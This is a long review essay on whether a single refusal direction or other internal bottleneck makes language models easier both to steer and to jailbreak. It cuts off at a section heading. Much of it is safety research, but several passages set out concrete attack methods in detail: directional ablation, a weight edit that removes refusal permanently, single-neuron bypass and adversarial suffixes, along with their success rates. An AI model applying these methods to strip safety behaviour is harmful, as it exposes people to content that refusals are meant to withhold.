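# Whether Centralized Internal Bottlenecks Make Language Models Easier Both to Steer and to Hijack

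## What an internal bottleneck is, and the two claims made about it

Chat assistants built on large language models refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Developers train this behaviour into a model after it has learned to predict text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and traced refusal in each to a single direction in the network's internal activity. A developer who has found this direction can use it to make the model refuse more, but an attacker who can reach it can also turn refusal off.

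Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, call the methods of that research "inherently dual-use" because a vector that suppresses a harmful behaviour can induce it just as easily. Their point is that anyone who understands a mechanism can use it or abuse it. The claim about bottlenecks goes further, holding that a model is easier both to control and to subvert when a behaviour is concentrated in a few places than when the same behaviour is spread more widely.

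### Activations, directions and probes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from those before it. Almost all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, usually thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector by itself. If h stands for the residual stream, then after layer ℓ

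h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the resulting vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can intervene simply by adding another vector, which the later layers will process like any other contribution.

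An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer for one token. Chat software wraps each user's message in a fixed template, and Arditi and colleagues focused on activations at the template tokens after the message, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun its reply.

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept or behaviour. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents a concept by moving its activations along a fixed line, and moves them further when the concept is more strongly present. Researchers measure how strongly the concept is present by projecting the activation onto the direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of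 the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do.

Researchers often look for directions with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. If a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it. The information can remain in the residual stream without any later layer acting on it, or the probe may have picked up some other property that correlates with harmfulness. This limitation matters little to a developer who only wants to detect harmful requests, but researchers who want to change what the model does have to intervene on the activations and observe the output.

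Safety training gives the model the behaviour that these experiments manipulate. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers usually train a model first on a huge amount of text, then on a smaller set of example answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a higher score for the kinds of answers human raters preferred. The later stages teach it to refuse, but they do not necessarily remove what it learned earlier. Barez and colleagues report an argument that safety training often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities the model still has. If so, an attacker can recover those abilities by removing the suppression, without teaching the model anything new.

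### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The commonest way to find a refusal direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), and r = d / |d|,

where |d| is the length of d, so that r has length one. Imagine a network whose activations have only two entries, with an average of (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and so r = (0.6, 0.8).

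Steering adds a multiple of this direction to an activation x while the model runs:

x' = x + a r.

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever part of x lies along r:

x' = x − r rᵀx.

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 3), the projection rᵀx is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Steering with a = 2 gives (3.2, 4.6) and raises the projection to 5.6. Ablation subtracts 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) and leaves (−0.16, 0.12), whose projection onto r is zero. This example exaggerates the damage from ablation, which removes one of two dimensions here but only one of thousands in a real model.

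Steering adds the same vector for every prompt, so it can overshoot if the strength is badly chosen. Ablation subtracts only the component an activation already has along r, which may be zero. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer but ablated at every layer and every token, which prevents later layers from writing the direction back into the residual stream.

Addition and ablation also answer different questions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) treats addition as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as evidence that the direction is necessary for it. Both inferences can be wrong. A model may go on refusing after an ablation because it holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, even though it had been using the ablated direction. An added vector may disturb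 several features at once, or produce refusal by a route the model does not ordinarily take. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures that could do so.

### Three things that go by the name of bottleneck

The literature uses the word "bottleneck", or the idea, for at least three different arrangements, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

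In the first arrangement, few dimensions carry the behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure this by "steering dimensionality", the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. Control should improve with each added dimension up to that number and then level off, and an answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions on two fairly small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One dimension was enough to control refusals that safety training had produced. But when they studied refusal in general, using a model's refusals and acceptances of the same harmless questions, even five dimensions did not control it reliably. Whether a behaviour has this kind of bottleneck therefore depends on the setting, and "refusal" may cover more than one behaviour. They also found several distinct directions that controlled safety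 refusal about equally well, so the single dimension that suffices is not unique.

A hub, by contrast, is a format or channel that many circuits share, whatever behaviour they serve. The residual stream is one such channel, but it is so wide that calling it a bottleneck would be uninformative. A narrower candidate is the shared workspace, or J-space, a small set of representations tied to words the model could say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a format "that many circuits read from and write to". A hub may carry hundreds of concepts, and the definition doesn't require refusal to occupy only one direction within it, or to pass through it at all.

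Finally, a behaviour may depend on few weights or components. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports an extreme case. A neuron here is one number inside the MLP of one layer. In seven models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, including five from the newer Qwen3 family, controlling one neuron was enough to produce harmful answers to an average of 91.7% of the requests in a standard test set. Ablating a refusal direction at every layer did about as well on the same models. The neuron's activity could also be used to detect harmful prompts, so the same component could be used both to monitor the model and to attack it. The experiment forced the neuron away from its usual response to harmful prompts, which is a stronger intervention than silencing it. It therefore shows that controlling one neuron can stop refusal,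 but not how much ordinary refusal depends on that neuron.

A model can have any of these without the others. Dozens of attention blocks and MLPs may each add a little along the same direction, which gives a one-dimensional behaviour with no critical component. A single attention head can write to many dimensions at once, so a behaviour could depend on one component and still need more than one direction to capture it. The arrangement of the components also matters more than their number. Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons where interfering with any one of them defeated refusal, so each additional neuron of this kind gives an attacker another way to break it. Additional components would protect refusal only if they formed parallel pathways, each able to produce refusal alone.

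### The two claims as predictions

The first claim is that a model is easier to steer when its behaviour passes through a narrower bottleneck. Compared with another model, or another version of the same model, whose bottleneck is wider, it should respond to a simpler intervention, more reliably, and with less damage to its other abilities. Because the claim is comparative, showing that steering works in one concentrated model cannot establish it. The claim would fail if widely spread behaviours were just as easy to steer, or if steering at a bottleneck regularly damaged unrelated behaviour because other functions share the same few dimensions. Such damage is a real possibility for hubs, which are defined by being shared across functions.

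The second claim, about hijacking, has two parts. The first is that an attacker with a given kind of access and a given budget should succeed more often against a model with a narrower bottleneck. The second is that successful attacks should work by changing the activity in that bottleneck. The first part would be in doubt if the same attacks succeeded just as often against a model with refusal spread over several pathways. The second part would be false for any jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should prevent) that worked while activity along the refusal direction stayed as high as in an ordinary refusal.

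A bottleneck may also explain only part of a model's vulnerability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how vectors that developers might add for control change the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a harmful answer. In most of the models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction, the bottleneck in this case, predicted the change. Removing the overlap only partly undid it, so something outside that single direction also contributes to the vulnerability.

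The cleanest test would change how concentrated refusal is without changing the rest of the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training of roughly this kind. It observes that refusal that depends on one mechanism fails open, meaning that the model complies when that mechanism is disabled. The method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then trains the model to refuse with that direction blocked. It repeats this process with all the directions found so far blocked together. The training is intended to produce a set of directions that can each trigger refusal alone, so that the model still refuses if some of them fail.

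In such a model, one claim could also hold without the other. A developer who wants the model to refuse more needs a direction that is sufficient for refusal, whereas an attacker who wants to stop refusal with a single ablation needs one that is necessary. With several parallel directions, each would be sufficient and none necessary, so the developer could still easily increase refusal using one of them, but the attacker could not stop refusal by ablating just one. The separation would be incomplete, though, because developers also want to reduce refusal when a model rejects harmless requests, which requires much the same operation as the attack.

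Such comparisons depend on how researchers measure success. The older method is to search an answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". But a model can apologise and then comply, or avoid the phrases and give nothing useful, so Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmful content separately. An intervention that makes the output nonsensical will also lower the refusal rate without helping the attacker.

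### What an attacker can reach

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. NIST distinguishes query access, the ability to send prompts, from model control, the ability to change the model's parameters through a fine-tuning service or openly available weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides model control further, separating attackers who can only upload training examples from those who can read and edit the weights. This distinction is useful for analyzing bottlenecks.

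An attacker who can only send prompts can affect the model's activations only through the tokens. A refusal direction is useful to this attacker only if some wording keeps activity along it low and the attacker can find that wording without seeing inside the model. A related model may help the attacker find it. *One Leak Away* (2025) considers a closed target that its developer built by fine-tuning a public model, so the attacker can prepare prompts on the public one. NIST also notes that attack strings researchers found by searching on open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and change) sometimes work on closed systems.

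An attacker with fine-tuning access can change the weights only indirectly, because the attacker supplies the examples but the training algorithm determines which parameters change. Experiments are needed to find out whether those changes fall on the bottleneck, and the attacker need not know that a bottleneck exists. OpenAI is closing this route on its self-serve platform. According to *Deprecations*, its list of services being withdrawn, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs there since May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers lose the ability on January 6, 2027.

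An attacker who has the weights can do everything the developer can: compute the direction, steer along it, ablate it, or change the parameters so that the model never writes it to its activations. The case for the hijacking claim looks strongest here, but spreading refusal out may also help least here, since the attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. With a closed model, the developer can work on the activations directly, while outsiders can only use text. A bottleneck could then favour the developer, provided that prompts have little effect on it.

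## Theoretical arguments for and against the trade-off

The simplest case for both claims is an argument from symmetry. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse depends on its activation x only through one number, the projection s = r·x onto the refusal direction r. Then

P(refusal) = g(s),

where g is a function that rises with s. Anyone who can raise s will get more refusals, and anyone who can lower it will get fewer. It makes no difference whether the person lowering s is a developer trying to stop false alarms or an attacker who wants help with a crime.

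Developers and attackers benefit equally from a centralized bottleneck only if both can reach the activations, both know r, and both find s equally hard to move, and each of these assumptions can fail.

### Access to the activations

Users of a closed model can only prompt it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that prompting cannot, in a strict sense, do what steering does.

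Their argument starts from the fact that a model has finitely many possible prompts, because its vocabulary and the length of text it can take in are both finite. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Steering shifts one of these points by a vector, and the result is very unlikely to be another of these points.

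Mishra and colleagues prove that, in randomly initialized networks built from smooth functions, a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching the natural activation of another prompt. They treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of falling in. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. An earlier result about training extends the proof to trained models. Separate theorems cover difference-in-means vectors, which depend on the same weights, and vectors chosen to force a match at one token, for which the match almost surely fails at the next token.

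The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it concerns exact matches. If refusal depends on s alone, an attacker needs only a prompt that makes s low enough, not one that reproduces a steered activation exactly, since infinitely many activations share the same s. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt's activation can come to a steered one.

Their comparison of attacks is more informative. On six ordinary chat models from 2024 and 2025, none larger than 8 billion parameters, steering succeeded on 98 to 100% of harmful requests, and a simple text-only attack succeeded on 77% to nearly 100%. Denying an attacker access to the activations therefore protected these models very little. The comparison also included a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave safely while an adversary perturbs its activations. The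 text attack never succeeded against that model, but steering still did 91% of the time. The scoring was crude. It counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and three of the smallest models scored around 50% with no attack. A better text attack might also have worked on the adversarially trained model. But the gap between 0 and 91% is too large for the scoring to explain, and it shows that a model can be highly vulnerable to someone who edits its activations while resisting at least one attack from someone who can't.

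### Knowledge of the direction

An attacker who does not know r exactly can still lower s, because adding a vector v changes s by r·v, which is negative whenever v points even partly against r. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 3), as before, s = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6r brings s to zero with a vector of length 3.6. Adding (−6, 0) does the same with a vector of length 6, but also moves x a long way in a direction unrelated to refusal. A poor estimate of r therefore means the attack requires a larger change to x, but does not prevent it.

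*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this point more generally. A small steering vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each entry of the activation. If J sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves Jv unchanged, so to this approximation infinitely many steering vectors are interchangeable.

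They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to v barely changed the results. They also extracted two vectors for each trait by different methods, and the two had similar effects even though their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. However, two vectors would also have similar effects if neither did much, and refusal was not among the traits. If the finding carries over to refusal, it favours attackers, because they can use any vector that works, while a developer who wants to understand or protect the mechanism needs the one the model itself uses.

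### Cost and purpose

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) presents a theory in which the desired behaviour increases in proportion to the length of the steering vector, while the probability of answering general questions correctly falls in proportion to the square of that length. Experiments on question answering and coding showed the predicted kind of decline.

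A short push therefore degrades the model's answers only a little and a long one degrades them a lot, whether a developer or an attacker applies it. But a developer who steers a deployed model degrades its answers to every question, including the great majority that have nothing to do with safety, while an attacker degrades only the answers to requests that matter to the attack. Some attackers won't mind a slightly worse answer, though one who needs real expertise from the model may find that a long push has destroyed it.

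Even with equal access, knowledge and resources, an attacker also has an easier task than a developer, who needs the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer innocent ones. Suppose the model refuses whenever s exceeds 2, and that a harmful request gives 2.1 while an innocent question about household poisons gives 2.2. No constant added to s will make the model refuse the first and answer the second. Adding a fixed vector only moves the point at which the model starts to refuse, so the developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other but can't reduce both. The attacker only needs to lower s until the model answers the harmful request.

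### When extra pathways help

Now suppose that refusal runs through k pathways, and that an attack suppresses each one with probability p, independently of the others. If refusal needs all of them, it survives only when the attack misses every one:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If any one pathway can produce refusal alone, the attack has to suppress them all:

P(failure) = p^k.

If an attack suppresses each of k = 4 pathways independently with probability p = 0.3, refusal fails with probability 0.76 when it needs all four pathways and 0.008 when any one is enough. A single pathway would fail with probability 0.3, so the extra three make refusal either much more fragile or much safer, depending on how they combine. If refusal needs any two of the four, it fails when the attack suppresses at least three, with probability about 0.08. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found resemble the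 arrangement that needs all four pathways, because interfering with any one neuron defeated refusal. Fail-closed training is meant to produce the arrangement in which any one pathway is enough.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same calculation to whole safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, the same as with only one technique.

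Engineers call this problem common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define such failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that they can undo the effects of redundancy. Even if only one tenth of each pathway's failures come from a cause that suppresses all four at once, the overall probability of failure rises from 0.008 to about 0.036. Each pathway still fails with probability 0.3, but the shared cause alone has a probability of 0.03, so adding more pathways can never bring the overall probability below that.

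A language model's pathways to refusal may all depend on the same earlier recognition that a request is harmful. If so, they share a common cause of failure, and a prompt that disguises the harm will disable them all, even if they are separate later in the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also finds that the additional refusal directions in ordinary models do not work as backups, since removing one direction is still enough to disable refusal.

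The formula p^k describes random faults, so it also does not describe the risk from an attacker who has the weights and can search for all k directions and ablate them together. An attacker who can only send prompts can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.008, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is about 0.55. Redundancy still makes attacks harder, but by less than the formula implies when the pathways share a weakness.

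Biologists describe a related trade-off in "bow-tie" systems, in which many inputs feed into a small shared core that produces many outputs. Cells, for instance, break down many nutrients into a few common molecules and build many products from those. Csete and Doyle (2004), in *Bow ties, metabolism and disease*, write that such structures mediate trade-offs among efficiency, robustness and evolvability, "with predictable fragilities". *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, lists flexibility as another benefit, because the system can accept varied inputs. According to *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity*, multiple paths through the core can make it robust, but a large enough disturbance there can disrupt the system or let other processes hijack it. The parallel with a hub in a language model is suggestive, but it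 is not evidence that refusal passes through such a hub.

### Wide models and narrow layers

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that a model with more dimensions is easier to attack, and that passing its activations through a narrower space can protect it. This appears to contradict the claim that bottlenecks make models easier to hijack. Their "paradox of linear separability" is that as developers scale models up to make them more capable, the models "also become more vulnerable to steering jailbreaks". They suggest that a wider activation space lets a model represent an abstract concept such as safety along a straight line, and that an attacker can then push the model's activations along that line.

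The paper's evidence for the link with width comes from prompts about positive and negative emotions, because some of the smaller models had no safety-trained version. In the last layer, activations for the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in smaller ones. Probes also did better in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. But wider models usually have more layers and parameters too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width. Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the paradox, because the smaller model was no harder to attack. Under a steering attack, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which separates harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly than larger models do, refused only 1% of harmful requests, while the much wider Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused 11%.

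The theoretical part of the paper uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. Take N activations x₁, …, x_N and toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function f in the family whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average the result over all possible tosses:

R = E[ max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For linear functions f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most L, the best w points along Σσᵢxᵢ, and so the maximum is (L/N)|Σσᵢxᵢ|. When we square that sum and average over the coin tosses, the cross terms cancel and leave the sum of the squared lengths of the activations. If the entries follow a standard normal distribution, as Teo and colleagues assume, each activation has a squared length of about D, the number of dimensions. The total is about ND, which gives, up to a constant factor,

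R ≤ (L/N)√(ND) = L√(D/N).

Since the bound shrinks as D falls, they expect an effective steering vector to be harder to find in fewer dimensions.

That last step does not follow. The bound limits how well a linear classifier can fit random labels, but an attacker uses real labels, harmful and harmless, and safety training has taught the model to treat those two kinds of prompts differently. If a model has D = 1 and its only dimension is s, the bound is as low as it can get, yet the attack could hardly be easier. Low complexity usually helps whoever is fitting the classifier, because a rule that works on the sample is then more likely to work on new cases. Fewer dimensions might even help an attacker who estimates a direction from a few hundred prompts. Also, a direction that classifies prompts well may not steer the model at all.

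Teo and colleagues inserted a layer near the start of each model that compresses the entire residual stream into fewer dimensions and then expands it again. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results list the compressed size as 2,048 dimensions, half the usual number, but a table of training settings lists 64. They fine-tuned the modified model on a few hundred harmful requests paired with refusals, and on harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model in the same way. They then used steering to attack each model and counted refusal phrases in its answers to 100 harmful requests.

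| Share of harmful requests refused | Original, no attack | Original, under attack | Fine-tuning alone, under attack | Narrow layer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In Llama, the narrow layer protected against steering with little loss of capability. A separate classifier rated 97% of the modified model's answers under attack as safe, so the model was not just apologising and then complying. Without an attack, it refused no harmless requests, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24% to 21%. In Qwen, the layer gave little protection against steering, and the mathematics score fell from 82% to 28%. Results were more favourable under directional ablation, where the modified models refused 97% of harmful requests in Llama, 78%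 in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, against 14% or less in the originals. All three models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent work, such as fail-closed training, tries to change how many directions can trigger refusal without changing the network's width.

The protection more likely came from fine-tuning changing how the layers after the narrow one produce refusal than from the reduction in dimensions itself. Halving D lowers the theoretical bound by only 29%, and a narrow layer near the start can't filter out a vector that the attacker adds after it. When Teo and colleagues moved the same layer later in Llama, refusal under attack fell from 0.95 to 0.67 about a third of the way through the network and to 0.45 at the end, which is lower than with fine-tuning alone. They similarly suggest that placing the narrow layer early leaves more of the network free to adapt to the lost information.

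Their other defence strengthens this doubt. In each layer it modifies, it applies a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between points, inside a single attention head and leaves the residual stream at full width. Refusal under steering was still 0.89 or higher in all three models. However, general ability fell, with mathematics scores dropping from 24% to 2% in Llama, from 51% to 15% in Gemma and from 82% to 28% in Qwen. The modified Llama also refused 28% of harmless requests even without an attack.

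Neither defence helped against text-based attacks. Adversarial suffixes are strings, found by automated search, that suppress refusal when added to a request. They succeeded 42% of the time against the original Llama, 43% with the narrow layer and 53% with the random projection.

A literal bottleneck can protect a model without contradicting the claim that bottlenecks make hijacking easier. That claim is about how few dimensions refusal uses, whereas a narrow layer limits how many dimensions all of the model's information has to share. Squeezing that information into fewer dimensions may force the model to mix refusal with other information, so that no single direction captures refusal any longer. This explanation is consistent with the probe results in Llama and Gemma, where the probes became less accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

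The narrow layer also reduced the developer's control. Adding the refusal vector made the original Llama refuse every harmless request, but the version with the narrow layer refused only 30% of them. Teo and colleagues count this as a successful defence, since an attacker might want to make a model useless. But a developer who wanted a more cautious model would add the same vector, and it would now work much less well. In Llama, at least, steering became harder for both attackers and developers, as expected under the symmetry argument.

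## White-box experiments on how centralized refusal is

The symmetry argument assumes that refusal depends on a single number, the projection of an activation onto one refusal direction. Researchers can test this in white-box experiments, where they read and change a model's activations or weights directly. Most of this work builds on Arditi and colleagues' study of 13 open chat models.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

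The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions as difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each combination of a layer and a template token. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and picked the one that best stopped refusals of harmful requests when ablated and caused refusals of harmless ones when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Because they picked the best of many candidates, the experiment shows that each model has at least one such direction, but not how many others it has.

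They then tested the chosen direction on new prompts. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier rated many more of their answers as unsafe, which is evidence that refusal depends on the direction. To test whether the direction is also sufficient, they added the vector while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

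An attacker who has the weights can make the ablation permanent. Each component that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix W, which turns the component's internal values z into a contribution Wz. Suppose the attacker replaces W with

W' = W − r rᵀW.

The edited matrix W' contributes W'z = Wz − r rᵀ(Wz), which is the original contribution Wz without its component along r. The residual stream is a sum of such contributions, so if none has a component along r, neither does the stream. The edited model therefore behaves exactly like the original under ablation at every layer. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way costs less than $5 in compute.

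They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to measure its effect on six of the models. Success depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

| Attack success rate (%) | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
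| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. The two families may also differ in how closely they follow system prompts. Anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt, so the last column better reflects the danger. The middle column is more informative about centralization, because it shows that the Llama-2 models still withheld most harmful answers without the refusal direction when they were given written safety instructions. They must therefore have some way of withholding these answers that does not use that direction.

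The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, scientific reasoning and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

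"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its result as an existence proof. The method used to extract the direction relied on rules of thumb and was probably not the best available, and the result might not hold in larger or proprietary models. It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### Harmfulness and refusal

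Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the closing template tokens. They had noticed that models refused much less without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

In most cases a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were close to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations thus reflect whether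 a request is harmful at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse it at the later one. In Llama-2, the directions extracted from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one could make the model refuse harmless requests.

To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a plainly harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction thus pushed the model towards "No" even when "No" meant that the request was safe. A reader objected that answering "No"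 is not the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports this pattern across languages in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When harmful requests were translated or rewritten in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes could still distinguish them from harmless requests, but Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in only 31% of the cases tested, compared with 80% for English and other widely used languages. The activations often did not project far enough onto the refusal direction. Probe results alone cannot show that the model used the information the probes detected.

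*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found similar evidence in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. Ablating the model's refusal direction reduced refusals on a test set from 25% to zero and left its moral judgements almost unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the activation from one request to another in matched pairs, starting with a single direction for harm and adding further directions that represent moral content. Copying more directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the harm direction. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 uses only a small part of the moral information available to it. The same kind of test suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on moral content more broadly.

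The same study seems to show a bottleneck at the last template token before the answer. It measures the effective number of dimensions there by the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th of a set of perpendicular axes. If n axes have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is n. It came to between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, one of them OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, but was above 33 for tokens inside the request in the three models with that comparison. However, the ratio gives most weight to axes with high variance, and Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction of OLMo-3 among the tenth with the lowest. The narrowness of this position therefore tells us little about how many dimensions refusal uses.

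### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a random vector until it met the same three requirements as before. Ablating the resulting vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than ablating difference-in-means vectors did. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

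They then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and form every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

These combinations form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the b's so that every direction in the cone would control refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Cones with more dimensions had more directions that worked poorly when ablated, and in the Qwen 2.5 family, performance fell faster in smaller models as dimensions were added.

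Finding a cone of refusal directions does not prove that refusal is more than one-dimensional, because a model that uses only one number can have a cone too. For example, a model might refuse whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 4. If the activation is (3, 3), removing either entry leaves a sum of 3, so the model complies. Ablating a direction at any angle θ between the two axes leaves a sum of 3 − 3 sin 2θ, which is never above 3. Every direction in that quarter of the plane therefore disables refusal when ablated by itself, and adding any of them makes refusal more likely. Together they form a two-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends only on the sum.

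Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different refusal directions work separately. When they ablated either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. Within a layer, ablating one direction leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged, but later layers may use the ablated direction to compute the other one.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several such directions in each model that disabled refusal more often than random vectors did, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together was more effective, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means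 direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They may be right, but independent signals can still feed into a single decision, as the two entries do in the example above. The search was also biased towards similar directions. Its example answers came from models steered with a difference-in-means vector, and they acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Either way, these cones do not provide backups, because ablating a single direction from the cone can stop refusal.

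### Removing several directions at once

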